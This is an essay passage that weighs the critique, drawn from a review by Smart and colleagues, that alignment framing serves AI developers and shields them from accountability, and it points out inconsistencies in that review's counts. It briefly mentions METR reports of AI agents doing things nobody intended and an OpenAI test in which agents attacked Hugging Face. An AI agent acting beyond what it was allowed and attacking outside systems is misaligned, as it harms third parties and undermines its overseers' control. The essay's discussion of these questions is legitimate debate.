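Critics' last objection is that the field's framing of its problem serves AI developers and helps them avoid accountability. Companies that sell AI models also employ many of the people who decide what alignment means. These companies profit if alignment research makes their products more attractive, and also if customers take the word "aligned" as a sign of safety. When a model does harm, describing it as misaligned draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the company's decisions about data, design and release.

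Smart and colleagues cite several of these critics, including Jessica Dai, who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". They also argue, citing Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, that the field's technical focus and its talk of AI as a threat to human survival let developers escape accountability.

Smart and colleagues' most concrete example is the European Parliament, which uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. They say the Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method made the models value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated that method. If so, a public body chose a product partly because it was described as value-aligned. They report no resulting harm. Their source is an article by Kris Shrishak, one of the co-authors, so a second account would be useful.

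Some researchers replace human raters with language models because people are slow and expensive. This leaves fewer people who can dispute the values that go into a model.

The counts in Smart and colleagues' review don't support the objection, because they cover how researchers treat values but not researchers' motives. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. According to the review, 29 papers gave the number of raters, and 77 percent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers are the other 23 percent, about 126 papers used human raters, which is more than the 94 in the review.

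A claim about motives also doesn't settle whether the technical problem is real, since people can profit from warning about a real danger. Organisations that don't sell models, such as METR, have also reported AI agents doing things that nobody intended. "Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment" criticises the field, and three of its six authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, so working for a developer evidently doesn't prevent such criticism.

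Motives still affect whose claims to trust. A customer has good reason to want an outside check on a company's alignment scores, just as a house buyer wants a surveyor the seller hasn't hired.

The charge about accountability could be true even if every developer were sincere. The word "misaligned" doesn't excuse anyone by itself. OpenAI was responsible for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, whatever the agents were trying to do. When a garage misaligns a wheel, the customer complains to the garage, and evidence that a product is defective usually strengthens the case against its maker. Officials and journalists might still be gentler with a company whose model was "misaligned" than with one whose product was "defective", but Smart and colleagues cite no test of this.

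Smart and colleagues criticize the word "alignment" and the people who control the research agenda. They want the research to continue, with anthropologists and other social scientists helping to shape it. The error they allege is mainly the assumption that the model is the thing to adjust, and the idea of a fixed standard plays little part in it. For example, a city council that asks only how to align its predictive-policing program has already accepted that the police should use one.
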